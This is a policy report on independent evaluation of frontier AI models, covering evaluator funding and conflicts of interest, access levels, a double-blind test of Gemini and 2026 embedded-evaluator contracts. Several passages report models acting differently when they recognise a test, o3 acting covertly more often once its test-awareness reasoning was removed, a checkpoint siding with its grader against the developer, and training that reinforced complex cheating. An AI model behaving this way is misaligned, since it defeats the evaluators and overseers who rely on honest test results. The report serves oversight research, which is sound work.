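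In a pooled fund, developers pay into a common account and someone else decides how to spend the money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first tranche of capital. The forum is the developers' association, so the fund would need trustees from outside it. Members could also leave a voluntary fund after several unfavorable reports. US law avoids this problem for the board that oversees company auditors by requiring listed companies and brokers to pay a fee to support it.

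| Source of money | Who could cut it off | Main weakness | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | The developer | A harsh report may cost the evaluator its client | A fixed term, with payment due whatever the findings |
| Free use or credits | The developer | The support is easy to overlook and to withdraw | Credits committed in advance and disclosed at list price |
| Donations | Donors | Income is uncertain, and donors have views and investments of their own | Many donors and gifts for several years |
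| Pooled industry fund | The member companies, if they can leave | Members may try to control grants | Compulsory payments and independent trustees |
| Public money | The government or legislature | Priorities may change with politics | A budget for several years, set in law |

Central payment does little by itself if each developer still picks its evaluator, because the evaluator would still worry about being chosen again. A pooled fund is more useful if its trustees also make the appointments, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

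### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

The largest sums so far come from an arrangement that Anthropic, its sponsor, considers second best. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 18 September 2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Faculty leads the work for Accenture. The tasks include attacking models to find weaknesses, testing their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended.

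If both companies keep to the plan, together they will spend at least $400 million a year on average. This is expected investment in capacity, so it does not show what Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate Claude. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it believes the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this view to the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic published in June. In the meantime, Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators.

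The fee is probably the smaller of Accenture's two conflicts of interest. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even $200 million from Anthropic would be roughly 0.3% of it. But Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use Anthropic's models. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture could therefore lose consulting business if it wrote a damning report on Claude, and limiting the evaluation fee would not address that conflict.

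Financial auditors had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, and Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. Accenture does have some reason to be strict, since its customers would blame it for recommending a dangerous model. The agreement is also not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can evaluate other developers.

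Still, Accenture fits poorly with Anthropic's own condition of economic independence. The two companies could reduce the conflict by giving people who sell Claude services no say over the evaluators' pay and promotion, and by publishing how much each company earns from the other. Anthropic could also have an evaluator that doesn't sell Claude services repeat part of Faculty's work.

### METR, donations and free tokens

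METR operates without fees from developers. It is funded mainly by donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading developers. In the six months before its August 2026 funding update, METR raised about $71 million in commitments. An evaluator with that much funding can withstand losing a client, although a commitment may cover several years of spending and other evaluators may not attract donors so easily.

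Donations don't remove every link to the companies. METR's funding includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. He has also funded work on AI risk for many years, and an investor several steps away has much less power over METR than a client would. A rule against company money doesn't prevent this kind of indirect link, but a public list of donors lets readers see it.

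METR also uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the token. The practice is long-standing, and METR acknowledged in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had provided compute credits and access not open to the public.

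Free tokens can make an evaluator dependent on the company that provides them, even if the company pays it no fee. Anyone can buy tokens for a released model, so an evaluator with enough money is less dependent because it could replace the gift. METR's fundraising makes its dependence fairly mild, but a small evaluator might have to give up the work. Tokens also become harder to give up once staff use them for everyday programming as well as tests. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

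Access to an unreleased model makes an evaluator more dependent on the developer than free tokens do, because only the developer can provide it. METR could refuse all free tokens and still be unable to examine OpenAI's next model without OpenAI's consent. METR's refusal of fees keeps its payroll independent of developers, but its research still depends on them for access.

Evaluators should at least count credits when they calculate how much they depend on a client. Suppose an evaluator has $10 million in cash income, including $1 million from a developer that also gives it $2 million in credits. The developer's share is 10% if the evaluator counts only cash, but 25% if it includes the credits ($3 million of $12 million). Developers could make credits safer by committing them for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator publishes. It would also be sensible to let the evaluator spend them without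 showing the developer which tests it is running.

### How OpenAI's four assessors earn their living

In November 2026 OpenAI appointed four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for scope, security, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but none for payment. This gap is odd because readers need to know who pays an assessor as much as how it handles disputes.

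METR's policy rules out a fee, so its donors pay its staff, while OpenAI provides access. OpenAI promises Apollo Research and Transluce "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It is unclear whether OpenAI also pays either of them a fee. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, describes a six-week pilot. Transluce also has a public independence policy.

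Goodfire sells its technology to AI developers. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The price is unclear here too. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help studying models' internals, and there is nothing wrong with a developer buying it. But the public should treat Goodfire as a supplier unless it is also free to reach and publish its own verdict.

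OpenAI's earlier practice suggests that some outside assessors receive payment. The marketing agency Stan Ventures, summarising OpenAI's policy on external testing, reported that OpenAI compensates assessors with funding or subsidised compute and never ties payment to whether the results are positive. That rule removes the most direct financial pressure on assessors, but a developer could still hire someone else next time. OpenAI could clear up most of the uncertainty by publishing one line for each assessor with the fee, the value of the credits and any other business between them.

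### Rules for keeping a distance

The independence rules discussed in Brundage and colleagues and in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, address ties between evaluators and developers that can remain even when the contract itself raises no concerns. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between a developer and an auditor. Financial auditing already has detailed versions of the main rules.

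| Rule | Problem it addresses | Version in financial auditing |
|---|---|---|
| No equity | The evaluator gains when the developer's value rises | US rules bar auditors from investing in the companies they audit |
| Limit on revenue from one client | The evaluator can't afford to lose that client | EU auditors must alert a listed client's audit committee when it provides over 15% of their fees for three years running |
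| Disclosure | Readers can't judge ties that they don't know about | US listed companies publish what they pay their auditor, by type of service |
| Cooling-off period | Staff hope for a job with the developer, or assess their own past work | A US audit firm must wait a year if a member of its audit team becomes the client's finance chief |
| Limit on other services | The evaluator has other business to protect | The EU caps most other services at 70% of the average audit fee |

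A revenue limit is the hardest of these to apply to AI evaluators. If no client could provide more than 15% of its revenue, an evaluator funded only by fees would need at least seven clients, and there are barely that many leading developers. The cap would push evaluators towards donors, governments or ordinary commercial work. A new evaluator might reasonably start with a higher limit that falls over several years, provided it publishes the figure in the meantime.

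Cooling-off periods have a drawback too, since the people best able to examine a developer have often worked for one. Barring them for a year or two from assessing their former employer, but not its rivals, would lose less expertise than barring them from all evaluation.

### Three conflicts

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) chose Scale AI as its first approved outside evaluator. Scale's main business was preparing training data for AI developers, so it could end up testing several of its own customers. Four months later Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta's shares carried no votes, but it had little need of them after buying 49% of the company and hiring its chief executive. Nobody has shown that Scale favoured Meta in a test, but it was no longer independent of Meta. A ban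 on equity would have covered this deal only if it applied to developers that own shares in evaluators as well as evaluators that own shares in developers. Because the institute approved Scale before the sale, an approved list also needs a rule that suspends an evaluator when its ownership changes.

The second case concerned disclosure. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, produced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems for testing models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, though its contract had restricted what it could say. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which it had verbally agreed not to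 train on. Epoch held back the rest.

The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The released model was different, the computing budget was smaller and the set of problems had changed, so the result doesn't prove that OpenAI misused the problems. But earlier disclosure would have let readers judge the first score properly, with almost no downside for anyone. The held-back problems were a stronger protection than the verbal promise, because a good score on them would have been hard to dismiss.

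The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion in the summer of 2026. The sale did not happen. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, a Chinese summary of that report, Goodfire's leaders concluded that they might create more value by staying independent and selling to several developers. The price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion, a possible gain of almost $4 billion for its owners. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had invested far less than that in Goodfire in 2025, $1 million.

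Goodfire's decision to turn down the offer suggests that it values its independence, at least as a business strategy. But its owners know that OpenAI might make another offer, and a rule that covers only current shareholdings would miss this. Evaluators should have to disclose any takeover talks with a developer from the past year or two, and agree not to start new ones until some months after they report. Disclosure is probably enough for Goodfire's present role, because OpenAI's researchers can check its advice. If Goodfire were to judge publicly whether OpenAI's models were safe, it should also have to accept the waiting period.

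### Evaluators that belong to the state

Government evaluators such as AISI and CAISI avoid most of these conflicts, since no developer pays their salaries. But they depend on the executive, which can change their leaders, budgets and purpose. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as freeing innovators from burdensome standards. A government that buys AI systems and wants its country's companies to win may not welcome a report that delays them.

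Defenders of state evaluators reply that voters can remove a government, while nobody outside a developer can remove its management for choosing a lenient evaluator. State evaluators can also use classified knowledge that no nonprofit has, and they do not lose a client when they publish an unfavorable report. Legislators can make them more independent of ministers by giving the director a fixed term, setting a multi-year budget and imposing a duty to publish. The defenders' reply is good where legislators have done this. When a minister renames an evaluator and narrows its remit by announcement, that suggests the protection is still weak.

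Compulsory fees from developers would make a state evaluator less dependent on ministers, but only if developers can't choose which agency inspects them. American banks could once choose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed the legal form of its bank, which moved it to a different federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw and had a reputation for being lenient. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis.

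## Deciding what an evaluator may see

Rules on appointment and payment mostly make an evaluator more willing to report what it finds. How much it can find depends on its access. Even a well-funded evaluator with no ties to the developer may miss a danger if it can only send the model questions for a week. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make the term concrete by dividing access into three choices: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how long the evaluator has.

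### The model, the information and the time

An evaluator with black-box access sends prompts to the model and reads the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. A finished model refuses dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers often screen what goes in and out. If such a model doesn't explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking the answer. A "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse, largely removes this ambiguity.

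Grey-box access gives an evaluator a partial view of the model's inner workings. This may include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. If a model gives a particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator that asks 500 times has a 95% chance of never seeing it. Log-probabilities would let the evaluator calculate the risk of that exact answer. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model further on examples the evaluator chooses. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden, which matters most when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model.

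With white-box access, an evaluator can read the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients (how changes to those numbers would alter the result). The evaluator can use both to look for signs that the model is lying or underperforming on purpose. The developer can keep the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, private by running the evaluator's tools on its own servers. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

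The developer also decides how much to reveal about training data, the settings in which the model will run, its own test results and its safeguards. The least it can offer on test results is a company attestation, a formal written statement that something is true. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. A more open developer would describe its methods and sample sizes, and the most open would share full reports and transcripts, so that the evaluator could catch a badly designed test.

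Evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Longer periods delay release and take staff time, and developers can also fairly object that a model may change so much in its last month before release that the evaluators end up testing a version the company never releases.

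Allowing more on one of these choices can only partly make up for restricting another. Access to log-probabilities saves time because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But a complete description of the training data won't reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that shows only in the model's internals, and a team with four days can make little use of a thousand pages of documents.

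Charnock and colleagues combine the choices into three access levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can use | What a clean result makes less likely | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, chain of thought and versions without safeguards; the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); an outline of the training data; details of safeguards | Dangers that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take special effort to elicit |
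| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, classifier responses and a detailed account of internal test methods | Dangers that further training or a targeted attack would bring out | Behaviour that shows only in the internals |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, full internal test reports and details of the datasets | Many hidden behaviours, including deliberate underperformance | Whatever current methods can't interpret |

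They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models that are much more capable than the last, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. They believe AL2 is clearly feasible for developers today. AL1, the lowest level, requires at least 20 business days, so the week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not meet it.

### How much confidence an audit supports

Even an evaluator with deep access to a model learns little about the company around it. The evaluator could read every activation in one model and never learn that the developer was training a more dangerous one. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose therefore also call for evidence about the organisation. The cost estimates are also theirs, and they consider them very uncertain.

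| Level | Evidence required | What the audit could catch | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of black-box access, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, logs, release records, staff interviews, a rerun of some internal tests | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, a skipped release check | Trouble in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
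| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access, continuous monitoring, records of all computing use, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident hardware and logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | New evasion techniques; sabotaged chips | Several million dollars a year |

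Most of the extra evidence at AAL-2 comes from people and records. To confirm that a company followed its own release rules, an auditor has to compare the written policy with the log of what happened and interview the staff involved. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon.

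Brundage and colleagues also propose that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, that is, count the refusal against the company. Financial auditors similarly qualify their opinion or decline to give one when they can't get enough evidence. The rule would discourage secrecy, but someone would have to judge which refusals are justified, and Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to do that.

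### What "no danger found" is worth

Brundage and colleagues give this example of what an AAL-1 auditor could conclude: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Even if that is true, readers may learn little from it, because the auditor had only three weeks and access through an API, the ordinary interface through which programs use a model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the auditor initially puts the chance that the model has this dangerous ability at 20%. Broad access would let the auditor find the ability 90% of the time and narrow access only 30% of the time, and neither test gives false alarms. If the broad test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%. If the narrow test finds nothing, it falls only to (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15%. The auditor could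 publish the same sentence after either test, although the broad test gives much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Readers can tell the two apart only if the report describes the evaluator's access. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most omit the level and type of access to the model. Most also omit the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. Describing the access takes a paragraph and reveals few secrets, so a governing body has little reason to accept a report without that description.

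A good test result can be hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo Research's tests, but Apollo warned that the model might have behaved well because it knew it was being tested. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with the model, which left little time to find out whether that was the reason.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo went further with a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and declined to give a formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo received early versions in late January 2026, shortly before the release, and found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary testing. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo didn't think the results were much evidence either way. Better experiments would have taken a significant amount of time to develop. Apollo was right to decline, because a cautious "nothing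 found" in a system card would have looked like an endorsement.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written in May with AVERI, sets out what Apollo would need. Part of its evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning partway through a task. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, it acted covertly in 24.2% of cases, up from 13.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator that can only send prompts can't run this experiment, because it can't edit the reasoning.

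Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. A newer technique, which translates activations into text, found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. These figures depend on Anthropic having read the activations correctly with methods that are still new. But even if the figures are several times too high, an evaluator that relied on the model's own words would miss much of the problem.

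Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access, at a minimum, to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks for steering, a technique that suppresses the internal pattern linked to test awareness so that the model treats the test as real. When Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview this way, certain kinds of bad behaviour increased somewhat.

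Apollo's most practical proposal is parity, which means giving outside evaluators an equivalent of any tool the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Parity is easy to provide because the tool already exists, and it prevents a company from relying on evidence that nobody else can examine. But a developer that tests its models poorly would have to give outsiders very little, so parity works best alongside a fixed minimum such as AL2. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it would do the extra work, but the o3 experiment is a strong reason to take it seriously.

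### The case for caution

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders can usefully repeat a company's tests, particularly when a result is surprising or falls just below a danger threshold. But developers have real secrets to protect, and the Forum warns that exact replication may be impossible where the methods would reveal trade secrets or need infrastructure that the company can't share securely. It says the developer should choose the time and depth of outside testing according to the risk and the assessor's qualifications. That is reasonable as good practice, but it lets the company being tested decide how closely outsiders can examine it.

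The most detailed account of the dangers is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The paper's matrix rates how much each kind of access would help an attacker. A "high" rating means that the attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table below shows part of the matrix.

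| Access | Stealing the model | Copying the methods behind it | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |
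| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall. Plain prompting also carries a risk, because someone who sends enough prompts can train a rival model on the answers, a practice called distillation. That is a poor reason to shut out evaluators, since any customer could do the same after release.

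The ratings are expert judgements about what an attacker could do, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of their real-world examples involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta had distributed the model itself, which developers avoid when they give access through their own servers. The matrix is therefore a much stronger reason to control how developers grant deep access than to refuse it.

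Most of the controls are ordinary computer security. Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, hardware security keys, isolated environments from which nobody can export data, and a check of the evaluator's own security before it gets access. Contracts can require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards and to report any breach. Charnock and colleagues add reading rooms on the developer's premises and a liaison who answers the evaluator's questions, which would also reduce the burden on the developer's staff. METR's staff at Anthropic go further by working inside the company.

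Hurel and colleagues also borrow the three access levels from Charnock and colleagues, but they move the raw chain of thought and the system prompt from AL1 to AL2. The parties to a contract that promises "AL1 access" could therefore disagree about whether it covers those two items, so they should list each item by name.

Some of the controls that help to detect theft also show the developer the test. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review the pattern of an evaluator's queries, and both sides to review logs of its sessions. Brundage and colleagues instead want an environment in which the company can't watch or influence the tests, because a company that knows the questions can prepare its model for them.

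### The double-blind test of Gemini

Evaluators usually test a model through the developer's API, which protects the developer's secrets but requires evaluators to send their questions in readable form. Those questions could end up in the next model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and inflate its score. OpenAI responded to this risk for the FrontierMath problems with a verbal promise not to train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), which Google and AVERI published in August, aims to replace such promises with encryption that protects both sides' secrets.

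Google held the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model. AVERI held unused questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests made by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute later ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in the Singaporean context. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft.

The method depends on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

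1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its questions and the code for its tests.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it. In this case the enclave ran on Google's cloud with an Nvidia H100 chip.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a hardware attestation. This is a fingerprint of all the software running there, signed with a key that derives from secret numbers burned into the chip. If anyone had altered the software, the fingerprint would not match the expected one.
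4. If they need to, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Both sides send their secrets to the enclave through encrypted connections. No code runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model, sends the results to the evaluator and shuts down.

Step 5 is difficult because each side's code also contains secrets, and nobody wants to approve code they can't read. The designers therefore let each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so AVERI can approve code it hasn't fully read and still know that the code can't send the questions back to Google.

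OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the questions nor Gemini's responses, and that the evaluators never saw the model's weights. AVERI graded the answers to its own questions and gave Google a confidential report. The pilot showed that such a test is possible, but the public received only a description of the method and no safety score for Gemini.

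The test fell short of its design in several ways, which MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* summarises from the joint technical report. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only approved operations was too large a job, so some of it stayed hidden and unchecked. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because the process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

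The last of these weaknesses is the most serious. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them. Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, so AVERI had to trust it for part of the proof that the enclave was secure. Nobody has suggested that Google cheated, and running the test on a rival's cloud, with independent verification, would largely remove the worry. The attestation also covers only the software in the enclave, which by itself doesn't prove that Google loaded the same weights its customers use.

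Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which should get easier with repetition. Applying the method to the largest models is a harder problem, because they need many chips and Flash-Lite fitted on one. Even so, the pilot was a large advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and AISI used GPT-2, which had long been public, and five rows of public data.

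In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies, where the questions themselves may be dangerous or classified. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined to study such evaluations. The method helps less with Apollo's problem. It stops a developer from learning the questions in advance, but a model can still work out from a question that it is being tested.

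### The history of a model

A double-blind test examines one finished model, but some of the most useful evidence may come from how the developer made it. In July 2026 Apollo called for outsiders to assess training runs as well. It is concerned that a model might start to scheme partway through training, and that later training might hide the scheming instead of removing it. According to MINT Research, Apollo proposes three levels of access: to model versions saved during training, to the training data, and to records of what the developer did each time it saw a warning sign.

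Apollo has tried the shallowest of these on a version of o3 that OpenAI trained for capability without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with whoever was grading it, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Saved versions can evidently differ a lot. But here the bad behaviour increased during training, so the result doesn't confirm Apollo's fear that it could become hidden before release.

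METR did not have this kind of access when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what the models had written to each other. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI examined that itself and reported that a training run had reinforced complex cheating, a finding no outsider has checked. Training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so Apollo suggests that a first pilot could use an outdated run.

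## The 2026 contracts that placed evaluators inside AI companies

Until 2026, most evaluators worked outside AI companies, on whatever version of a model the developer sent them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced agreements for evaluators to work inside the company for weeks or months. The two companies' terms differ most in how freely evaluators can choose their questions and talk to staff.

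### The September pledges

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluation in September, when both were under pressure. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had published their findings on the Hugging Face break-in in late August. Days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September essay that developers bring outside evaluators into their labs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. He also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow Anthropic and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

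That phrase is vague. Many employees of a large developer never see the training code or the plans for the next model, so a company could restrict an evaluator heavily and still claim to treat it like some of its employees. Mother Jones quotes a more useful definition that METR offered in October, which says an evaluator should ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools.

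OpenAI also set out a more cautious position in September. It said developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also said assessors should control their findings, while developers could protect sensitive information. OpenAI's later agreements fit this position fairly well but are much harder to reconcile with Altman's promise.

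Late that month, six companies signed a one-page White House document that included independent evaluation among its four safety measures. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it did not specify how to carry out the evaluations. Evaluators published a letter setting out their minimum conditions, which were independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

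### Negotiating over what evaluators could publish

In private, both companies at first wanted much more control than their chief executives had suggested. On 5 October they were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, whose account appears in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, according to one of them.

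The negotiators discussed two ways to stop embedded staff from carrying secrets to rivals. The developer's employees could watch the embedded team work, or the evaluators could have to stay away from the developer's rivals temporarily. Both would have made evaluations worse. Employees are unlikely to speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague watches. A ban on working for two developers at once would make an evaluator more dependent on its only host and prevent anyone from comparing the two companies first-hand. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any ban the negotiators kept can apply only to individual staff.

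Both companies disputed parts of the Reuters account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators that had worked with Anthropic before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish, but Anthropic would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its usual practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

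Even if these replies are accurate, developers may still have considerable control over evaluators. Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal between technology companies and their suppliers. But an evaluator's confidential information may include the evidence for its conclusion, so a developer could weaken a report by withholding that evidence, without changing the conclusion. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

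### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It sorts evaluators into three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.
- In the third, they also have access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights.

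METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

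Of the exclusions, architecture is the most likely to matter. A model's architecture is its basic design, and some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes the model harder to monitor. An evaluator that can't examine the design may still notice that the written reasoning has become less informative, but would have trouble explaining why or predicting whether the next model will be worse. Anthropic excludes architectural details because it sees a high risk that they will leak. It could address that risk with a narrower rule, such as letting one or two METR staff read a description on Anthropic's premises.

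Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in what it calls narrow, predefined categories, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives the same three subjects as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the missing text. This right should discourage doubtful redactions, because METR's objection would embarrass Anthropic. How broad the categories are still matters a great deal. Anthropic removed important evidence from a separate METR report in November because it was proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

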